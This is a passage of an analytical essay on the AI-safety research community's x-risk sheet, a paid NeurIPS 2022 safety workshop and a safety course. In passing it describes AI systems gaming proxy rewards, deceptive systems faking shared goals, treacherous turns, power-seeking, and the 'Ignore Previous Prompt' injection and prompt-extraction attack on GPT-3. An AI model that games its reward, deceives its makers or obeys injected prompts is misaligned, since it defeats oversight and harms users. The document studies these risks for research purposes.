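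The paper answers several objections. Some researchers argue that they have to build more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to advance capabilities and then use the results. Other teams believe they should build powerful AI first because their motives are the purest. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably hold such a lead, and think the resources might do more good in safety research. Their advice to wait makes sense for most researchers, who would add little to general progress anyway. But if some dangers appear only in the most capable models, safety researchers who wait would start studying them only after somebody else had built those models.

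### The fifteen questions

The sheet has three parts. Questions 1 to 8 are about long-term impact on advanced AI systems, questions 9 to 14 are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and question 15 leaves room for anything else. Seven questions require text and eight have a box to tick.

| | Subject of the question | Answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the work is supposed to reduce existential risk | Text | Sets out the main argument, ideally with likely objections |
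| 2 | Hazards, vulnerabilities or failures that it reduces directly | Text | Ties the work to particular dangers, such as deception or weaponised AI |
| 3 | Factors through which it reduces risk indirectly | Text | Brings in diffuse effects |
| 4 | A future scenario in which it prevents sudden, large-scale loss of life | Text | Separates work that could prevent a catastrophe from work that is merely beneficial |
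| 5 | Strong theoretical assumptions, no test on leading models or tasks, or great sensitivity to settings | Tick | Detects fragile results, which are less likely to influence future AI |
| 6 | A task at which no practical system could plausibly do much better than people | Tick | Detects problems that human-level AI might solve anyway |
| 7 | Dependence on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability | Tick | Detects approaches that won't scale or that fail when people make mistakes |
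| 8 | A heavy cost in intelligence, other capabilities or economic value | Tick | Detects methods that companies may not adopt without firm regulation |
| 9 | How the work improves safety more than general capabilities | Text | Sets out the case that the balance improves |
| 10 | A way in which it hastens general capabilities or existential risk | Text | Makes authors look for drawbacks |
| 11 | Progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study | Tick | Detects capabilities externalities |
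| 12 | Help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, planning or self-improvement | Tick | Detects capabilities externalities |
| 13 | An ability that, in people, goes with general intelligence or education | Tick | Suggests that progress may just mean a more intelligent model |
| 14 | Safety gains that accompany or result from other advances in AI | Tick | Detects safety gains that come with large externalities |
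| 15 | Clarifications and uncertainties | Text | Deals with loose ends |

A tick is a warning sign, though not a decisive one. The reasoning is least obvious for question 6. If people are already about as good at a task as any machine could be, an AI system that matches people will be good at it too, whether or not anyone did safety research on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika contrast such tasks with finding trojans. No unaided person can do that by looking at the inside of a neural network, so human-level AI won't automatically have the skill.

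Question 7 combines two separate worries. One is the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. The other is the maxim that any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable.

The sheet does not produce a score. According to a standard sentence at the top, individual answers "do not decisively imply relevance or irrelevance" to reducing existential risk. This sensibly discourages judging a paper by its number of ticks, but it also means that a paper cannot fail, whatever the answers.

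### From altered photographs to a system that games its goal

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five example sheets. The first is for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, whose method for making image classifiers hard to fool became a common baseline. It trains the classifier on the most damaging small changes to each picture. In symbols, training looks for the model settings *θ* that solve

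min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], with ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*

where *y* is the correct label for picture *x*, *L* measures the classifier's error, and *δ* and *ε* are, as before, the disturbance and its limit. Working from the inside outwards, an attacker finds the disturbance that causes the largest error, and training then adjusts the model to make even that error small.

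It takes several steps to get from this to existential risk. People cannot write down exactly what they value, so a future AI system may pursue a proxy, such as the score that another network gives to its behaviour. A powerful system will look for whatever earns the highest score, including behaviour that exploits mistakes in the scoring network. It then acts like an attacker who knows the network's inner workings and searches for an input that fools it. The kind of training that Madry's group developed might make the scoring network harder to fool, which would give the system fewer ways to score well while harming people. In their answer to question 4, Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine such a system with significant power over human lives, in which case a badly protected proxy could lead to catastrophe.

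They recognise a gap in this argument, which is that the usual measures of a disturbance's size may be irrelevant to proxies, and they hope that researchers will find a suitable replacement. The gap seems larger than they allow. In Madry's setting the attacker must stay within *ε* of a real picture, whereas a system that games its proxy can move any distance from normal behaviour, and the scoring network may make its worst mistakes on the strangest behaviour. Hendrycks and other colleagues had themselves complained in 2021 that research on attacks relied too heavily on small disturbances. The sheet's second, less ambitious argument is that future systems may include cameras and other visual parts, which will need protection against altered images.

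Only boxes 6 and 8 are ticked. The sheet gives no reason for the tick in box 6, but presumably it is there because tiny changes to a photograph don't fool people, which leaves little room for a machine to do markedly better. The reason given for box 8 is that adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, slower to train and harder to build. Most classifiers in practical use therefore did without it, although researchers were trying to reduce these drawbacks.

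The same loss of accuracy counts in the paper's favour under question 9. A method that reduces general ability has no capabilities externality, so Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that it directly improves the safety-capabilities balance. Both answers are reasonable by themselves. But a safety method can reduce general ability so much that it certainly doesn't advance capabilities and probably doesn't get used, and the sheet offers no way to weigh one against the other.

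Under question 10, they mention that other research had used adversarial training to improve language models. They leave boxes 11 and 12 empty because they regard this as a one-off improvement outside Madry's paper.

Madry and his colleagues did not write the sheet, but it is worded as though they had, describing the method as one that "we identify as a strong defense". Two of the other example sheets are for papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, on anomaly detection and on text adventure games that test moral behaviour. The remaining two are for papers by other people, on trojans and on the tendency of AI agents to seek power. If outsiders can write a competent sheet for a paper, such a sheet is not much evidence of what the paper's own authors believe.

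### How easily a paper can claim relevance

Almost any safety paper can be linked to existential risk if indirect effects count. According to the sheet for *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), the research could lead to better decisions, which would lower the risk of conflict and so reduce the pressure to turn AI into weapons. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) is about predicting people's emotional responses to videos. Its sheet gives the argument that values come from experience and much of experience is emotion, so a system that can predict emotions is a step towards one that understands human values.

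*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has a more direct case. It measures whether language models have knowledge that could help someone make biological or cyber weapons, and how well developers have removed that knowledge. Yet its sheet also contains a long causal chain in which cyberattacks cause economic turbulence and political instability, which make war between great powers more likely, and such a war makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

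Each step in these chains is at least possible, but authors don't have to estimate how probable the steps are or how much one paper changes those probabilities. If a chain had five independent steps, each with an even chance of being right, the whole chain would hold about 3% of the time. An author who gave the chain those odds could submit the same sheet as one who thought it nearly certain.

Hendrycks and Mazeika defend counting a paper's indirect effects. They argue that anyone who demands a direct link between a paper and a failure is assuming that accidents have a single root cause and unfold linearly. Accidents in complex systems have many causes, some of which reinforce each other, so they think it is more useful to ask how each contributed. They quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who calls safety culture "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". The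 737 MAX crashes, which Hendrycks had cited the year before, fit this view well, since one contributing factor was the pressure to keep up with a rival, which an engineer could not have fixed by replacing a part.

They are probably right about accidents, and a form that covered only direct effects would have excluded much useful work. But their argument doesn't help a reader tell a paper that improves safety culture from one whose authors have just written "safety culture" under question 3. The answer to that question in the sheet for Madry's paper is a list of phrases, with one remark in brackets about creating a metric.

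The second half of the sheet is partly a safeguard against this. Someone who finds a cheaper way to train every kind of model could claim under question 3 to have lowered the cost of safety features, but should also tick boxes 11, 12 and 14. The safeguard works only if authors judge their own work honestly, and dependence on self-assessment is a common weakness of such forms. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023) reviewed frameworks for assessing AI risks, found that they relied mainly on assessors' subjective answers to questions or checklists, and recommended developing objective tools.

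Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements were the beginnings of such a tool. But the instructions for question 9 require only "a sketch, overview, or case", and suggest that authors argue that they have improved safety without appreciable externalities, which they can do without measuring anything. *Safetywashing* (2024) went further and recommended reporting every new safety evaluation's correlation with capabilities.

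An author can also fill in the sheet without believing the argument. The first question is how the work "is intended" to reduce existential risk. Questions 2 and 3 start with "if", and question 4 requires only a possible scenario. None of the 15 questions covers how likely the author thinks a catastrophe is, or whether that affected the choice of project. Lena, the invented doctoral student who won a prize without changing her estimate, could therefore write an excellent sheet.

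Hendrycks and Mazeika intended the sheet to help researchers analyse their own work and to help other interested parties evaluate it. They did not claim that filling it in would persuade researchers of their own arguments, though writing an argument down may have that effect.

### The question that works against the author

Question 10, "Red Teaming", is the main exception to the sheet's favourable slant. Red teaming means deliberately attacking one's own side to find its weaknesses. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe Question 10 as a devil's advocate question that "presses the author(s)" to identify drawbacks.

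The sheet does lead some researchers to acknowledge risks from their own work. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, acknowledges in its sheet that better models of what people want may lead to further gains in capability, "hastening existential risk from advanced and general AI systems". *HarmBench* (2024) provides a standard way to test attacks on language models and defences against them. It notes that automated attacks could make AI systems more reliable, which would strengthen the economic incentive to let them act autonomously.

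The admission usually comes with a reason not to worry much. *HarmBench* argues that its clear contribution to preventing misuse outweighs the danger. According to the example sheet on trojans, better detection might make armies trust AI more, but they would have strong incentives to use it anyway. For the text adventure games, Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that they and their co-authors made a language model faster to run, but add that other tools already did the same. Their sheet on power-seeking has only "N/A" in this space.

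Each of these assessments may be correct. Researchers do not generally publish safety research that they think is harmful, and Hendrycks and his co-author chose their examples from papers that they thought reduced existential risk, so the paper never shows a completed sheet for a project that should not go ahead.

The most thorough use of the sheet by outsiders is probably in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which is about finding errors in a model when nobody knows the right answer. For example, if a model gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite 50%, at least one of those estimates must be wrong. The authors answered "Not applicable" to the question about direct effects because their tests only detect unsafe systems and they refused to endorse any way of building safe ones. They ticked box 7 because people had written most of the tests, and warned under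 question 15 that a consistent model can still be dangerous.

They answered question 9 in one sentence: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." If they did, concern about externalities changed what they published. The sheet may not have caused that concern, because people who answer 15 voluntary questions about existential risk probably had it already.

### Who filled it in

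At least eight papers include an x-risk sheet, not counting the examples in the original, including two not yet mentioned. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) is a conceptual paper about aligning AI at the level of individuals, organisations, nations and the world. *Representation Engineering* (2023) is about making AI systems more transparent.

| Date | Paper | Origin |
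|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* | CAIS and collaborators |
| October 2022 | *How Would The Viewer Feel?* | CAIS and collaborators |
| November 2022 | *The Expertise Problem* | Others |
| January 2023 | *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* | Others |
| June 2023 | *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* | Others |
| October 2023 | *Representation Engineering* | CAIS and collaborators |
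| February 2024 | *HarmBench* | CAIS and collaborators |
| March 2024 | *The WMDP Benchmark* | CAIS and collaborators |

There are probably others, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Five of the eight came from the people who designed the sheet or their close collaborators, so they don't show whether it persuaded anyone else. The three from other groups are more informative, but two of them appeared within a few months of the NeurIPS workshop that offered prizes for such analyses, and the prizes may have been part of the motive.

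They also adapted the form. *The Expertise Problem* answers the tick-box questions in prose, which leaves room for qualifications. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* mainly claims "a diffuse reduction in X-risk", on the grounds that people who devise technical solutions will do better if they understand the society in which those solutions have to work. That may be true, but a good political science textbook could help in the same way.

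It is unclear whether any conference or grantmaker ever made the sheet compulsory. The papers describe it as a framework that Hendrycks and Mazeika "suggested" or a set of questions that they "proposed", which suggests that it was not a condition of acceptance. It is also unclear whether anyone still used it in 2025 and 2026, since the latest of the eight papers dates from March 2024. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a large database of risks from AI, included the original paper among its sources and kept it in the March 2026 edition. This is little evidence that the sheet was still in use, however, because a database of risks is more likely to draw on the paper's list of hazards than on its questionnaire.

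### When NeurIPS made a statement compulsory

In 2020, NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include a statement on the work's broader impact, a much wider subject than the x-risk sheet covers. The statement had to address possible consequences for society, both good and bad, and did not count towards the page limit. Reviewers could also flag papers with ethical concerns for a team of ethics experts to examine. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

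In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in that year's proceedings. They treated anything over 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter statements by hand. By this count, 185 papers, or about 10%, had effectively opted out. The rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, compared with 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of ML. Theory researchers could have excused themselves, but three-quarters of their papers still included some discussion.

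Most statements were short, with an average of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Authors also emphasised the positive. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement against 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" against 0.6 of "limitation". Word counts are a crude measure of attitude, since a sentence about avoiding negative effects contains the word "negative". But one would expect this pattern if authors had nothing to gain by criticising their own papers, and the researchers listed the incentive to play down harm among the problems with the rule. They also found that some authors had investigated the ethical issues carefully, and concluded that requiring statements can promote reflection.

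Part of the difficulty was that authors did not know what the conference wanted. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), a close study of the statements, describes the official guidance as limited. It also cites research in which authors were confused about how anyone would assess the statements and wanted examples to follow. The organisers of the 2021 conference consulted authors, who wanted more guidance and more flexibility, and then replaced the separate statement with a checklist on responsible research. The checklist included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could decide where in the paper to do so.

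The 2020 rule is an imperfect comparison for the x-risk sheet because a statement about privacy or fairness does not commit anyone to a view on extinction. The rule might have met far more resistance if it had required one. Still, it shows roughly what a requirement can achieve. It reached nearly everyone at the conference, including people who would never have volunteered, and most of them wrote a short paragraph. The x-risk sheet drew much longer answers from far fewer people, many of whom already cared about the subject.

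Hendrycks and Mazeika gave better guidance than NeurIPS had, explaining every question and providing five completed examples. Ashurst and colleagues had put the right incentives first among the lessons of 2020, but an author who filled in an x-risk sheet in the summer of 2022 could expect no reward except perhaps a clearer idea of the project. The NeurIPS workshop on ML safety offered a financial incentive later that year.

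## What researchers wrote when the NeurIPS workshop paid for existential-risk analyses

The seven-hour workshop took place online on 9 December 2022. Hendrycks organised it with Nicholas Carlini, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. Hendrycks, Carlini and Steinhardt had worked on the 2021 agenda, and the workshop covered the same four areas of ML safety. The NeurIPS programme page, *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, lists six half-hour talks, a panel discussion with the speakers, and 133 posters.

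Most of the talks had technical titles. Sharon Li spoke about models that encounter data unlike their training data, Dorsa Sadigh about robots, and David Bau about editing the information stored in a model. Only Sam Bowman's title, "What's the deal with AI safety?", suggested a talk about the field as a whole. But titles are a poor guide to what people said, and the panel, which lasted almost an hour, could also have discussed extinction.

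The posters covered very varied subjects, including anomalies in particle accelerators, attacks on electricity pricing, and making a streaming service forget a user's romantic comedies after a break-up. Thirty of the 133 titles contain "adversarial" or "adversary", and five contain "alignment" or a related word. The workshop evidently attracted people who did ordinary ML research, as the organisers had hoped.

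*Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the conference accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals, or 59%, compared with about 21% in 2026. The workshop's acceptance in 2022 therefore shows that the conference was willing to host the subject, but hardly that it considered existential risk a priority.

### Two descriptions of one workshop

The organisers described the workshop differently to different audiences. On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where many readers already worried about AI, they said its main distinction was that it discussed existential risk explicitly. On the programme page, they did not use the word "existential" and referred instead to "long-term and long-tail safety risks" that the research community needed to address early.

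The forum post *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* and the programme page also describe the four research areas differently. In the post, the organisers said that interpretability research could reveal the goals of advanced AI systems. They also wanted work on preventing agents from pursuing unintended subgoals and on making them "corrigible", which roughly means willing to let people correct them or switch them off. None of this is on the programme page, where the examples of systemic safety include better decisions by public servants.

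Both descriptions are accurate. The organisers did not explain the difference, but they needed the conference's approval, and Hendrycks had toned down the 2021 agenda for much the same readers. A researcher who chose the workshop from the programme might not have known that existential risk was one of its themes. Some people who never visited either forum probably competed for the prizes, since they could have heard about them elsewhere, but the most explicit invitation again went to readers who needed the least persuading.

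### What the money was for

Half of the $100,000 in prizes was for the best papers. To win part of the other half, researchers had to "adequately explain how their work relates to AI x-risk" and engage with existing arguments for existential risks or with strategies to reduce them. Submissions closed on 30 September. The announcement does not give the number or size of individual awards. It also does not mention the x-risk sheet, so researchers were apparently free to use another format.

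The requirement to engage with existing arguments was sensible because it ruled out a vague closing paragraph about how powerful AI might be dangerous and gave authors a reason to read those arguments. But the word "or" in the requirement meant that authors could discuss strategies for reducing the risk, such as better detection of trojans, without considering the central question of whether the risk was large enough to worry about.

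An author who read the arguments carefully and rejected them would still have engaged with them, as the letter of the rules required, but she might have doubted that the organisers of a workshop on existential risk would pay her for it. The same applies to an author who concluded that her paper had no bearing on the subject. A prize for the best-reasoned analysis, whatever its conclusion, would have produced better evidence of what researchers thought.

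### The winners

It is unclear who won the $50,000 for existential-risk analyses or how many papers included such an analysis. At least two papers won best-paper awards, which came from the other $50,000 in prize money.

One was *All's Well That Ends Well*, by Charlie Griffin and three colleagues at Oxford. Oxford's Department of Computer Science reported the award in *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. They worked on side effects, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase. Their solution subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the agent has moved the world from some reference state. They proved that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on its environment.

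A simplified version shows how this can work. Let *d*(*s*) be the distance between state *s* and the starting state *s*₀, and charge the agent *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *d*(*s*ₜ) at every step. When the charges are added up, all the intermediate distances cancel:

[*d*(*s*₁) − *d*(*s*₀)] + [*d*(*s*₂) − *d*(*s*₁)] + … + [*d*(*s*_T) − *d*(*s*_{T−1})] = *d*(*s*_T) − *d*(*s*₀) = *d*(*s*_T)

A robot that moves a vase and then puts it back receives no net penalty, but one that breaks the vase cannot undo the penalty. Griffin and his colleagues tested their penalties in grid worlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares.

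The other winner was Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), which showed that simple handwritten text could make GPT-3 abandon its instructions and do something else, or reveal the instructions a developer had given it. Their company's website lists the best-paper award. They warned that even unskilled people with bad intentions could exploit the model, "creating long-tail risks". The programme page uses similar wording, though a misbehaving chatbot in 2022 was far from an existential catastrophe.

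Both papers fit the ML safety agenda well, and researchers could admire either without thinking about extinction. Since the best-paper awards were separate from the awards for discussing existential risk, they are weak evidence of how convincing anyone found the arguments.

### Catastrophe in the abstracts

Another way to see what people wrote is to look through the abstracts, the short summaries at the head of each paper. NeurIPS published one for every poster except one, although a few break off early. "Extinction" and "existential" occur in none of them, and "X-risk" occurs in one. Five contain "catastrophic" or "catastrophically", but in one of these the word is part of a technical term, "catastrophic forgetting", which means that a model loses old skills when it learns new ones. That leaves five abstracts with some mention of disaster:

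| Subject of the poster | Words used | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems whose aims change over time | "pose an X-risk" | An artificial general intelligence acts on aims that conflict with human values |
| Penalties for side effects | "catastrophic side effects" | An agent gets a reward function that leaves out something important |
| Language models that misread negated instructions | "catastrophic consequences" | People give such models real-world responsibilities too early |
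| Agents that learn misleading correlations | "fail catastrophically" | A robot that did well in tests breaks down in real use |
| Monitors that catch unsafe predictions | "catastrophic consequences" | A critical system acts on a wrong prediction |

Only the first is plainly about existential risk. In the last three, the danger is that the system isn't good enough, and engineers called such failures "catastrophic" long before anyone paid for existential-risk analyses. The side-effects paper is somewhere in between, because many arguments about existential risk start from a misspecified goal, but such a goal can also cause harm as minor as a broken vase.

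However, the abstracts don't reveal all the analyses. *The Expertise Problem* and *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* were both posters at this workshop and are two of the eight papers known to include an x-risk sheet, but neither abstract mentions existential risk. Both papers cover the subject in a separate questionnaire and otherwise present the research in the usual way. If other papers did the same, the prize may have produced dozens of analyses without changing how anyone introduced a paper.

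A technical abstract does not show a lack of concern either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had warned for years that people might lose control of AI, wrote *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* with nine other researchers. They trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, a leading Go program. It won more than 99% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than half when KataGo searched enough to be nearly superhuman, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. The abstract concludes that systems which are normally superhuman may still be less robust than people. Someone worried about existential risk could use that result to support their case, but the abstract does not make the argument.

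Sometimes other people connected a paper to existential risk when its researchers had not. One poster described tampering with a vision model to produce misleading pictures of what its parts respond to, and presented this as something a human adversary might do. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter issue from the day of the workshop, suggested that the finding could matter if an artificial general intelligence tried to deceive its creators. The newsletter covered 15 of the papers, mostly in technical terms, and rarely raised the prospect of dangerous AI elsewhere. Such an analysis is useful to readers whoever writes it, but this one is not evidence about the researchers because it came from the newsletter.

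### Three authors' arguments, and what came later

In three of the posters, authors addressed existential risk themselves. Two are the papers with x-risk sheets, and the third is the one with "X-risk" in its abstract. It is unclear whether any of the three competed for the prize.

*The Expertise Problem*, by Oliver Daniels-Koch and Rachel Freedman, is about training AI systems on human feedback. Existing methods treat every judgement as equally reliable, but a doctor can judge medical advice more reliably than a legal contract. Daniels-Koch and Freedman adapted a standard benchmark to include teachers with different kinds of expertise and tested ways of choosing whom to ask. In their sheet, they do make an argument about existential risk, connecting a better understanding of human preferences with safer advanced systems. They also acknowledged a drawback, which suggests that they did more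 than rewrite the abstract in more dramatic language, although Question 10 had asked for a drawback.

*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, by Betty Hou and Brian Green, deals with whose values an AI system should follow, using content moderation as its example. Their claim of a diffuse reduction in existential risk mostly restates the paper's topic.

The third, *Alignment as a Dynamic Process*, by Paul de Font-Reaulx, has existential risk at the centre of its argument. Alignment researchers have often assumed that a dangerous artificial general intelligence would have fixed aims, so the right ones must be chosen before it acts. De Font-Reaulx thinks there is a substantial probability that its aims would change as it learned, as a person's do. Researchers would then need to design the process by which aims develop, so that it settles on behaviour compatible with human values.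 The paper contributes to the debate about what form the risk might take. Its research would have little point without that risk, so the analysis was not an addition to finished work by someone from another field.

None of the three expresses doubt that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but this is very weak evidence that doubt was rare. If a third of all the analyses had been sceptical, a random sample of three would still have contained no sceptics with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. The sample also wasn't random, because it includes only authors who published an x-risk sheet or used the term in an abstract, and sceptics are less likely to do either.

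Later papers would be better evidence because the prize money was no longer available, and one case is suggestive. Javier Rando, Daniel Paleka, David Lindner, Lennart Heim and Florian Tramèr presented a poster on the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images. They found that the filter was meant to block sexual content but let through violence and gore, and they recommended that companies document such filters properly. The abstract doesn't mention long-term danger. About six months later, when there was no obvious financial reason to discuss catastrophe, Paleka and Tramèr co-wrote *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, which includes an unusually careful x-risk sheet.

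This still doesn't show that the workshop influenced Paleka and Tramèr. They may have held the same views all along, but had less reason to discuss extinction in a paper about an image filter than in one about superhuman models. To tell a change of view from a change of subject, someone would need to follow the researchers behind all 133 posters for several years and compare those who wrote an analysis with those who did not. Nobody seems to have published such a study, and the researchers who wrote the three analyses are too few for their later careers to settle the question.

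### Why a paid analysis is weak evidence of belief

The organisers paid for discussion of existential risk, so the amount of discussion cannot show how much researchers cared about it.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 10% of the authors at a workshop are seriously concerned about existential risk. Without a prize, 20% of the concerned authors and 1% of the others write an analysis. With a prize, those figures rise to 60% and 30%, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

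| | No prize | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned authors who write an analysis | 20% of 10% = 2% of all authors | 60% of 10% = 6% of all authors |
| Other authors who write one | 1% of 90% = 0.9% | 30% of 90% = 27% |
| All authors who write one | 2.9% | 33% |
| Share of those analyses that come from concerned authors | 69% | 18% |

At a workshop with 133 papers by different authors, the number of analyses would rise from about 4 to about 44. Someone counting them might report an elevenfold increase in concern, even though concern had not increased. Each analysis would also be weaker evidence of its author's views than before, because most would now come from people who were not concerned. With other numbers the effect would be smaller, but it would disappear only if unconcerned authors ignored the money.

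The quality of the analyses is somewhat better evidence than the quantity, because finding a real weakness in an argument takes more effort than repeating the argument, and people make more effort over things that interest them. But the prize also rewarded quality, and researchers are practised at writing persuasively about the importance of their work because they do it in grant applications.

Selection would have been a separate problem even without the prize money. People already concerned about existential risk had more reason to submit a paper to a safety workshop and needed less time to write an analysis, and the forum announcement was aimed at them. Some authors were also close to the organisers, or were the organisers. Carlini, Steinhardt and Bowman each co-wrote a poster, and David Krueger, another invited speaker, co-wrote five. This was not improper, since workshops exist partly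 to bring such people together, but the prize could not be credited with any thoughtful analyses in their papers.

The incentive makes unconcerned people look concerned, while selection brings in people who were really concerned before they heard of the workshop. Correcting for only one of these biases would not be enough.

### Whether writing the argument can persuade the writer

The best argument for the prize is that people sometimes come to believe what they have argued, which psychologists call self-persuasion. A researcher who has heard of existential risk only through jokes can easily dismiss it. To explain how her own work bears on it, she has to find a version of the argument that makes sense to her, think of a concrete way things could go wrong, and put her name to it. Some people who did this for the money may have found the argument better than they expected.

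The rules helped because authors had to engage with existing arguments. The organisers recommended *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, where Hendrycks had listed objections as well as reasons for concern. Even an author who remained unconvinced would then have known the arguments, and CAIS wanted most ML researchers to know them. A good analysis is direct evidence of success at that narrower aim, unless its author already knew the arguments. It was also hard to produce one in autumn 2022 without doing some of the thinking, because ChatGPT came out two months after the deadline. An organiser who repeated the prize today would have to allow for authors who get a competent analysis from a language model in a minute and barely read it.

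The effect may well have been modest. An author who knows she wrote something for a prize can explain why she wrote it without concluding that she believes it. Authors could also distance themselves from the fears by attributing them to "some researchers". And someone who examines an argument closely may find it weaker than expected. An experienced robustness researcher who had to trace every step from altered photographs to the end of civilisation might well have noticed the gaps and become less concerned.

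The workshop might also have influenced people who wrote no analysis. It presented existential risk alongside respectable research on image classifiers, with well-known researchers as hosts, so a doctoral student could conclude that the subject was no longer embarrassing. This effect on reputation is plausible and perhaps more important than any effect on the prizewinners, but it depends on how much participants heard about existential risk during the workshop's seven hours. The programme page gives little sign that they heard much, and the two poster sessions left only 90 minutes for 133 posters.

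### After the workshop

It is unclear whether anyone offered money for existential-risk analyses at a later NeurIPS workshop. CAIS did not always refer explicitly to existential risk when it addressed ML researchers. *MLSN 8 Mechanistic interpretability using law to inform AI*, an early 2023 issue of its safety newsletter, begins by explaining that the newsletter should be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community", and does not mention existential risk. It reports on one of the workshop's posters, in which Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how a small language model identifies the right name to end a sentence with. It also covers legal standards as a guide for AI behaviour, and proxy gaming, which Hendrycks had once said was obviously relevant to existential risk.

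CAIS returned to explicit language in May 2023 with the Statement on AI Risk, which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody paid the researchers who signed it, so their signatures are better evidence of belief than a prize essay. But the statement was one sentence long, and signatories did not have to explain how their own research affected the risk.

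## What students said before and after the ML Safety course

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the workshop, CAIS surveyed the attitudes of students who had just finished ML Safety Scholars. This summer programme included a new course by Hendrycks, Introduction to ML Safety. CAIS paid the students for completing the work, whatever they concluded about existential risk, so their answers are better evidence of belief than an analysis written for a prize. But CAIS reported no answers from the start of the summer, so there are no "before" figures, and the students described from memory how they had changed.

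### Seven sections, with existential risk at both ends

Hendrycks spent eight months preparing the course, which is for people who already know some ML. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, CAIS observed that most existing teaching material assumed an unusual openness to existential risk from AI. It didn't want to take this for granted if it was to bring in more ML researchers. The course has seven sections:

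| Section | Lectures | Assignments | Where existential risk comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; review of deep learning | One written, one coding | Overview of potential existential hazards |
| Hazard analysis | Breaking risk into components; models of how accidents happen; extreme, unprecedented events ("black swans") | One written | Part of the lecture on the components of risk |
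| Robustness | Deliberate attacks; black swans | One written, one coding | Possible guarantees that a model won't take a treacherous turn |
| Monitoring | Anomalies; uncertainty; transparency; Trojans; unplanned behaviour | One written, two coding | Trojan detection as a route to detecting treacherous turns |
| Alignment | Honesty; aversion to power; machine ethics | One written, one coding | Systems that seek power |
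| Systemic safety | Better decisions; cyberdefence; cooperative AI | None listed | Catastrophic conflicts between AI systems |
| Additional existential risk discussion | Arguments for existential risk; specific hazards; the safety-capabilities balance; how people and AI shape each other; review | A final reflection | The whole section |

The assignments are mostly technical. In the coding exercises, students implement methods from research on adversarial robustness, detect anomalies, look for Trojans, and use transparency tools to find inconsistencies in language models trained to make ethical judgements. The lecture on accidents covers ideas from older industries, such as the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer of defence has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up.

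The monitoring section ends about halfway through the course, after 12 of the 23 lectures. A student who stopped there would know that existential risk was one of the reasons for the course, because the first slide, which *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* quotes, lists the analysis of existential risks as one of the course's four purposes. She would also have seen the overview of hazards in the introduction, and had probably heard that a method for finding Trojans might one day expose a deceptive system. This last point is uncertain because CAIS published its description of the lectures on forums where readers already worried about AI, and it may have stressed such connections more there than Hendrycks did in the recordings.

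After twelve lectures, she would know that her teacher was worried about extinction, but she would not have heard his full case for it. The second half of the course includes the lecture on the general arguments for why AI might pose an existential risk, and the one on how a catastrophe might come about, for example through AI weapons, highly persuasive AI, or a system that pretends to share its makers' goals. It also includes the lecture on honest models and the final assignment, which encourages students to evaluate the arguments for themselves.

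CAIS described this order as typical of a specialised course, where the broader importance of the material comes last. It also suits the founders' plan of attracting people with interesting technical problems. The drawback is that students who find the coding too hard or run out of time never reach the arguments.

### A summer of full-time study

CAIS advertised ML Safety Scholars on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and through effective altruism groups. Applicants could see from the *Summer 2022 ML Safety Scholars Application* that the programme was meant to prepare undergraduates for research on AI safety. More than 450 people applied, and CAIS admitted just over 100.

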